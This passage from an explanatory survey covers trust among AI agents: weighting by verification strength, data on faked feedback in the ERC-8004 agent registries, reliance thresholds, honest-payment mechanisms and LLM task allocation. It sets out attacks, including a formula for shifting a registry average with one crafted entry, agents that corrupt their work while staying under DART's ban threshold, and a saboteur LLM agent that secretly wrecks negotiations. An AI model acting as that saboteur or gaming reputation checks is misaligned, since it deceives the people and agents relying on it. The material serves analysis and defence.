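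In the paper's example, a client needs a security audit of software that handles $10 million. Agent A has completed 92% of 500 debugging tasks, but its ten security audits have passed only automatic scans. Agent B has done just 50 debugging tasks, but experts have reviewed its 30 security audits and found 85% of them successful. The policy engine ignores the debugging records and favours B.

The choice is sensible, but it can't yet be justified with numbers, because the framework weights outcomes by the strength of the check but defines strength only as a ranking. Suppose all ten of A's audits passed. If a scan counts as much as an expert review, the beta model gives A 0.92 and B 0.83. If a scan counts one fifth as much, A's estimate falls to 0.75. B ranks above A when a scan counts less than about 0.38 as much as a review, and nobody has measured how much it should count. Chishti and colleagues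 list this among the open problems. They also note that agents and verifiers may collude, and recommend assigning verifiers at random and having others repeat the check. They have not tested the framework.

### ERC-8004 in use

ERC-8004 is the only one of the three newer designs with a public record of use. It has an identity registry, a reputation registry for feedback, and a validation registry for independent checks. In the draft by De Rossi and colleagues, an agent that accepted a task authorised the client to rate it. The version that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 dropped this requirement and rejects feedback only from the agent's owner and operators (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*). Anyone else can rate an agent without having dealt with it. The original rule would have kept strangers from lowering an agent's score, though an owner could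 still have authorised a second account of its own to praise the agent.

The standard does not define an official score. A built-in function averages the feedback, but the reader must supply a list of the reviewers to include. In effect, whoever draws up this list does the manager's job. The designers expected separate services to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that these do not exist yet. They collected all the entries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026:

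| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback entries | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Entries without proof of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers with signs of common control | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left without those reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
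| Median cost of one entry | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Several reviewers' accounts trace back to the same first source of funds. This is a sign of common control but not proof, because unrelated customers of one exchange can also receive their first funds from the same account. However, the largest groups of accounts also gave the same few scores and labels to one agent after another, which suggests automation.

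The numbers do not share a scale either. Some reviewers rate from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, sometimes under the same label, and 730 entries on Base that exceed 100 record revenue. Since values can be almost any size, a single entry can move an average anywhere. To change the mean of n entries from M to a target τ, an attacker submits the value

(n + 1)τ − nM

The most-rated agent had 1,552 entries with a mean of 99.9, and one entry of about −155,000 would bring that mean down to 0. If the registry capped values at 100, an attacker could still raise an agent's mean from M to τ by adding n(τ − M)/(100 − τ) ratings of 100, rounded up, where n is the number of existing ratings. An agent with four ratings that average 80 would need four more to reach 90. On all three blockchains, the median agent with ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 needed only one.

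So far there has been little to steal. The median agent on Base had received about 70 cents in payments that the researchers could trace to it. That is still 259 times the cost of an entry, and a registry with the same rules would be a much more attractive target if more money were at stake.

The procedure for challenging entries has rarely been used. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, examined the first 10,000 agents about ten weeks after they registered. They had 980 feedback entries, 645 of them from a single address, and no reviewer had revoked any. An agent with an unfair rating can post a reply, but the reply does not change the average. Neither study found meaningful use of the validation registry.

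Xiong and colleagues recommend that every entry refer to a verifiable payment or task, that the registry use a median instead of a mean, and that it limit the influence of reviewers who share a source of funds. They have not tested these changes, and the first two would be of limited help. An owner can pay its own agent from a second account and keep the money, so proof of payment does not show that the customer was independent. A median is little affected by a few extreme entries among many honest ones, but rated agents on Ethereum have an average of two entries each, and three fake ones would outnumber those. Limiting the influence of each source of funds is more promising, although a determined attacker can use several sources.

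*AgentValve* (2026), a scheme for authorising payments between agents, limits fake identities in another way. Honest agents decide how much capacity to extend to a part of the network, and the accounts there cannot increase that capacity by creating more identities. Honest agents must still decide how much to risk on a stranger.

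## Deciding who gets the task

To decide whether to place an order, a client with an estimate of 0.7 also has to consider what it could gain, what it could lose and what else it could do.

### The reliance threshold

Let G be the trustor's gain if the trustee succeeds, L its loss if the trustee fails, and A the value of its best alternative, such as using another agent, doing the work itself or dropping the task. If the trustee succeeds with probability p, relying on it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. This is more than A when

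p > (A + L)/(G + L)

Suppose a client gains 40 if a bookseller delivers. The threshold depends heavily on the other two numbers:

| Situation | A | L | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative, small loss | 0 | 10 | 0.20 |
| Good alternative, small loss | 20 | 10 | 0.60 |
| No alternative, large loss | 0 | 160 | 0.80 |
| Good alternative, large loss | 20 | 160 | 0.90 |

A client using the fixed threshold of 0.55 from Falcone and Castelfranchi's example would reject a seller with an estimate of 0.4 in the first situation, where ordering is worthwhile, and accept one with an estimate of 0.7 in the last, where it isn't. If the alternative is worth more than G, no estimate is high enough to justify ordering.

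For a single order, the certainty of the estimate makes no difference. The order can only succeed or fail, and the estimate already gives the probability of success, so sellers with records of ⟨6, 2⟩ and ⟨69, 29⟩ are equally good choices at 0.70. Certainty matters when the client places many orders at once, because an estimate that is too high would affect all of them, and when the client can learn from one order before placing the next.

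### When the most reliable agent is not the best choice

Agents also differ in what they charge. Ramchurn, Mezzetti and colleagues (2009), in *Trust-Based Mechanisms for Robust and Efficient Task Allocation*, give the example of a film company with an image-rendering job worth 300. Three contractors could do it, and each bears its cost whether or not it succeeds:

| Contractor | Cost | Chance of success | Expected value minus cost |
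|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 0.9 | 120 |
| 3 | 200 | 1.0 | 100 |

Contractor 2 is the better choice, even though contractor 3 never fails. Contractor 3's extra 0.1 probability of success is worth 30 to the company but costs 50. Contractor 3 would be better if the job were worth more than 500.

### Announce, bid, award

The contract-net protocol, which Reid Smith described in 1980, is a standard way for agents to hand out tasks:

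1. The trustor announces a task, with its requirements and a deadline for bids.
2. Agents that want the task send bids, which might state a price and a delivery time.
3. The trustor compares the bids and awards the task to one agent.
4. That agent does the work and reports the result. It can announce parts of the task to other agents in the same way.

Under the protocol, the trustor decides how to compare bids. A random trustor picks any bidder, while a statistical trustor picks the one with the best record of successes. A cognitive trustor follows Castelfranchi and Falcone's analysis and judges ability, willingness and the environment separately.

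This hypothetical example shows when the third approach is worth the extra effort. A drone delivers 95% of parcels in calm weather and 20% in storms, while a van delivers 75% in any weather. Four out of five days are calm, so the drone's overall rate is 80%. All the agents are willing to make deliveries and charge the same price.

| Trustor | Choice | Parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Either | 77.5% |
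| Statistical | Always the drone | 80% |
| Cognitive | The drone in calm weather, the van in storms | 91% |

The cognitive trustor needs to know the weather. If its forecast is wrong on a fraction e of calm days and the same fraction of stormy days, it delivers 91 − 27e percent of the parcels. It therefore does better than the statistical trustor unless the forecast is wrong more than about 41% of the time.

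However, this comparison gives the cognitive trustor information that the statistical one lacks. A statistical trustor that kept separate counts for calm and stormy days would soon make the same choices without any theory of ability. Modelling ability and environment separately has a clearer advantage when the trustor has not yet seen an agent in particular conditions. With ten agents and ten kinds of weather, separate counts need evidence for a hundred combinations. A model with one number for each agent and one for each kind of weather has only twenty numbers to estimate, but it will be wrong about any agent that the weather affects in an unusual way, such as the drone.

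### Paying agents to be honest

The film company can make the best choice only if it knows each contractor's cost and chance of success, and contractors may lie about both. Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with creating rules under which participants do best by telling the truth.

In the well-known Vickrey auction, the winner's payment depends on the other bids and not on its own. In the rendering example, the company would pay contractor 2 the amount that leaves the company as well off as with the next-best contractor. Contractor 3 offers a net value of 100, so contractor 2 gets 270 − 100 = 170 and makes a profit of 20.

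This rule makes contractors honest about their costs but not about their chances of success. If contractor 1 claims it always succeeds, its apparent value is 300 − 100 = 200, and it wins the job. The company pays it 300 − 120 = 180, which leaves it a profit of 80 on a job it will fail half the time.

Ramchurn and colleagues build on a solution by Porter and colleagues, which delays payment until the result is known. The winner gets the full value of the job if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. In both cases, the company subtracts the best net value that the other contractors offered:

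| | Payment after success | Payment after failure | Average payment | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1, claiming 1.0 | 180 | −120 | 30 | −70 |
| Contractor 2, honest | 200 | −100 | 170 | 20 |

A negative payment means the contractor pays the company. Contractor 1 now loses money by exaggerating, while contractor 2 earns the same average profit as before.

A contractor can also honestly misjudge its own ability. In a later version of the example, one company thinks its images are good enough for a feature film, and the client disagrees. Language models that overestimate their chances of success would cause the same problem. Ramchurn and colleagues therefore have every agent report how likely it thinks each agent is to succeed, and combine these opinions, typically as a weighted average.

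This creates a new reason to lie. Suppose two agents can do a task worth 1 at no cost, and their averaged opinions put the probability of success at 0.7 for agent 1 and 0.8 for agent 2. If agent 1 falsely rates agent 2 at zero, agent 2's average falls to 0.3 and agent 1 wins the task. Under a simple extension of Porter and colleagues' payments, agent 1 would have an expected profit of 0.1 from lying and nothing from telling the truth.

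The remedy is to pay the losers too. Each loser gets the value of the task if the winner succeeds, minus the winner's declared cost whether or not the winner succeeds. The winner bears its own cost. Every agent also pays a charge, B, that does not depend on its own report. Each agent's expected profit is then the expected net value of the whole allocation minus B, whoever wins. Agent 1 expects 0.8 − B if it tells the truth and 0.7 − B if it lies, so it has no reason to take the task from a better agent.

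### What honesty costs the client

Paying everybody can be expensive. With B = 0.6, each of the two agents receives 0.4 after a success and pays 0.6 after a failure, so an agent that expects the winner to succeed less than 60% of the time would refuse to take part. To include agents whose ratings might be as low as 0.3, the client has to lower B to 0.3. If the winner's chance of success is 0.8, the client then expects to pay a total of 1.0 for a task with an expected value of 0.8.

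Ramchurn and colleagues give a formula for B that reduces the payments, and in one of their examples the organiser always makes a profit. But payments do not balance in general, so somebody may have to subsidise the system.

The client must also report the result honestly. If the film company falsely claimed that contractor 2 had failed, it would collect 100 instead of paying 200. The paper argues that the client has a reason to be honest because it wants a good contractor to stay in business, but this is less convincing for a client that will never need the contractor again. With repeated rounds, an agent could also accept early losses to drive out its rivals and recover the money later.

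### When the incentives hold

Zhao, Ramchurn and Jennings (2015), in *Efficient Task Collaboration with Execution Uncertainty*, studied which settings allow payment by results to keep agents honest. They proved that it does so in general if and only if every agent's valuation is multilinear in the success probabilities. This means that, with all the other probabilities fixed, the value v depends on any one probability p as follows:

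v(p) = p × v(1) + (1 − p) × v(0)

For example, if a parcel has to pass through two couriers with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, a client who values delivery at 1 values the arrangement at p₁ × p₂, which is multilinear, whereas p₁² × p₂ would not be. In practice, agents must be neutral towards the risk of failure. A traveller with a flight to catch may value a 90% reliable taxi at much less than 90% of the value of one that is certain to arrive, and the guarantee does not cover such cases.

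Even when the condition holds, an agent does best by being honest only if the other agents are honest too. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a stronger guarantee is impossible in settings like this.

They state the same condition for the rule that combines opinions. A weighted average and a product both satisfy it, but taking the lowest opinion does not, nor does discarding reports far from the average, a common defence against liars.

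Ramchurn and colleagues, by contrast, say any combining rule works. Zhao and colleagues omit the proof of this part of their result, and it is hard to see why the condition is necessary. Both papers treat the combined figure as the true probability of success. Under that assumption, each agent's expected profit is the total net value minus a fixed charge, whatever the rule, and lying can only worsen the allocation.

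That shared assumption is the more serious weakness. Suppose an agent knows that a rival has just lost most of its staff, and believes the rival has a 0.2 chance of completing the task. If the agent's opinion has a weight of only one tenth, reporting 0.2 will hardly change the average. The agent's payment depends on whether the task succeeds, so it does better to report zero and pull the average closer to what it believes.

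### The cost of computing the best allocation

With several clients and tasks, the organiser has to find the assignment with the highest expected net value. Ramchurn and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem is larger than in an ordinary auction because the value of a task depends on who performs it. If 20 clients each want the same five tasks and any of 15 agents can do each one, there are 20 × 15⁵ options, or about 15 million.

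In practice, agents bid on only some of the tasks. The researchers' program solved cases with 50 agents and six tasks within a minute. With 20 clients and 15 performers, the longest running times were:

| Tasks | Longest running time |
|---|---|
| 5 | 34 seconds |
| 8 | 40 minutes |
| 10 | 3 days |

Newer computers would shorten these times, but the time grows exponentially with the number of tasks. The organiser must also solve similar problems repeatedly to work out the payments. A contract net avoids most of this work by awarding one task at a time, but it can miss the best combination. For instance, it might award a task that several agents could do to the only agent that can do a later one.

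### Why newcomers get no work

A client that always chooses the agent with the best record can overlook better agents indefinitely. Suppose an established seller delivers 60% of orders. A newcomer starts with an estimate of 0.5 in the beta model, so it never gets an order, even if it would deliver 95% of them.

Exploration means sometimes choosing an agent for what the trustor could learn. Suppose a client tries the newcomer once, stays with it if the order succeeds and returns to the established seller if it fails. Using the beta model's flat prior, the first order succeeds with probability 0.5. A success raises the newcomer's estimate to 0.67, so each later order succeeds with probability 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.633. Over n orders, the client can expect this many deliveries:

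0.5 + 0.633(n − 1) with the trial, and 0.6n without it

The two plans are equal for four orders. For twenty orders, the trial gives 12.5 deliveries instead of 12. A client with only one order has no reason to try the newcomer, even though the result would help every other client who sees it. If every client has only one order, nobody tries the newcomer. A shared system can solve this by sending newcomers a small fraction of the tasks, preferably tasks where failure does little harm, as graduated authority does.

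A contract can instead put some of the risk on a new seller. Suppose each attempt costs the seller 30. If the client pays 50 for a success and nothing for a failure, the seller expects a profit only if its chance of success is above 0.6. A seller that knows its chance is lower will therefore decline, even if the client knows nothing about the seller's ability. The method fails with an overconfident seller, which will accept and lose money. Exploration does not require the seller to know its own ability, but the client pays for the failures.

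The client still has to decide how much to offer. Cerutti, Burnett and Oren, in *Representative Agents and the Contract Negotiation Cold Start Problem*, base the first offer on an imaginary average agent. At each level of effort, this agent's chance of each result is the average over all providers. A linear program finds the lowest payments that the average agent should accept, with higher payments for better results. If a real provider declines, the client raises its offer by the smallest possible step and tries again.

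The researchers tested this in simulated societies of 100 providers, with ten societies for each of three mixtures of good and poor providers. Starting from the lowest possible contract, clients had to raise their offer an average of 32 to 47 times before a provider accepted. Starting from the average agent's contract, they had to raise it between 0 and 8 times, even after the researchers altered the average agent's abilities by up to 0.2. Starting from a random contract, or from the cheapest in a sample of contracts, gave results in between.

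These figures measure how quickly providers accept, not how often they succeed or how much the client overpays. A client that starts from the average may pay a provider more than the least it would have accepted, whereas one that starts low reaches the cheapest acceptable contract. Cerutti and colleagues found that averaging over a sample of providers worked almost as well as averaging over the whole society, but a client new to the system would still need someone to supply that sample.

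### DART: reputation in allocating tasks to LLM agents

Kumal, Liu and Xu (2026), in *DART*, combine several of these ideas in a system for LLM agents. For each task, every agent gets a suitability score:

score = λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L

M is the match between the agent's skills and the task, ρ is its reputation, and L is its current workload, all between 0 and 1. The three weights add up to 1. The system then chooses an agent at random, with probabilities proportional to e^score, so agents with lower scores still get some work.

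As published, this rule explores a great deal. Scores can differ by at most 1, so the best possible agent is at most about 2.7 (e) times as likely to be chosen as the worst. In a group of 19, a perfect agent competing with 18 of the worst possible would get the task only 13% of the time. Elsewhere, the paper describes choosing the highest-scoring agent, so the version the researchers tested may have explored less.

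They compared versions of the system in five simulated runs of 150 rounds, with 19 agents and tasks such as querying databases and using an operating system:

| Version | Tasks completed | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill match only | 89.1% | 2.1 |
| With reputation | 90.4% | 1.9 |
| With reputation and workload | 90.9% | 3.1 |
| Full system without rewards and penalties | 90.1% | 1.5 |
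| Full system without anomaly detection | 91.6% | 2.5 |
| Full system | 93.3% | 2.3 |

The full system's advantage of 4.3 percentage points over skill matching is probably real, although five runs are few. Reputation alone added 1.3 points, which is well within the variation between runs, so the experiment gives little evidence that reputation improved the choice of agent. It is also unclear why removing rewards lowered performance, since rewards do not appear in the published formulas for choosing agents or updating reputations.

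In a second simulation, Kumal and colleagues added three agents that behaved well for 29 rounds and then began to corrupt their work. The system took two rounds to remove the agent that corrupted all of its tasks, 11 rounds to remove the one that corrupted 70%, and 20 rounds to remove the one that corrupted 60%. It removed no honest agents. The success rate was 87.6% during the attack and 99.8% afterwards.

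The system bans an agent when its average anomaly score over its last five tasks reaches 0.65. Under the published weights, an agent with suitable skills scores at most about 0.9 for a corrupted task and close to zero for a good one. An attacker that corrupted three of every five tasks would average about 0.56 at most and never be banned. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test attackers that know the threshold.

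### Knowing whom to trust without acting on it

LLM agents can also judge each other correctly and then decide badly. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, five agents negotiated over a project with five issues and four options for each. A deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but there was always at least one deal that all four honest agents could accept. The same agents negotiated twenty times in a row, carrying over only their trust scores.

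In the main setting, honest agents gave the saboteur their lowest trust score in 82.5% to 100% of assessments by the fifth game, depending on the model and the scoring method. But giving agents these scores alone did not significantly increase the number of agreements. The paper defines the trust–agreement gap as the highest agreement rate a model could reach with the same scores under any instructions, minus the rate it actually reaches.

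Nobody can test every possible instruction, but any instruction that works better shows that the gap is at least that large. The researchers therefore took scores that Grok 4.1 Fast had formed without guidance and replayed the games with advice on how to use them when proposing and voting. In the setting with one hard bargainer, the agreement rates were:

| How agents formed trust scores | Scores only | Same scores with advice |
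|---|---|---|
| Beta reputation system | 35.5% | 66.0% |
| Fixed list of criteria | 37.0% | 65.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% |

Without trust scores, Grok reached agreement in 45.5% of games. The advice might have helped regardless of the scores, so the researchers also tried it with uninformative scores. Agreement was 49.0% when every score was 0.5 and 55.5% when the scores were random. Neither result was significantly better than having no scores, but given the 55.5% result, some of the improvement may have come from the advice itself.

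The benefit also depended on the setting and the model. With two hard bargainers, replaying Grok's scores with advice raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when each used its own criteria, but advice did not significantly change its agreement rate. Both models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may use such scores better.

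Most failed negotiations nearly succeeded. In about 90% of Gemini's failures with trust scores in the main setting, at least one proposal that every honest agent could have accepted failed because one hard bargainer and the saboteur voted against it. The bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but in only 0.8% of cases its reasoning showed that it recognised its own vote was decisive because of the saboteur's opposition.

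The bargainer overlooked its chance of getting a better deal, which it needed to compare with the reliance threshold. Suppose the proposed deal is worth 77 to it, no deal is worth 67, and it hopes for a deal worth 92. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance of getting the better deal is above (77 − 67)/(92 − 67) = 0.4. Because a saboteur is certain to vote no, the better deal needs the vote of every other honest agent, so the chance may be well below 0.4. The agents mostly used trust to decide whether a proposer was sincere, but they also needed it to predict how the others would vote.
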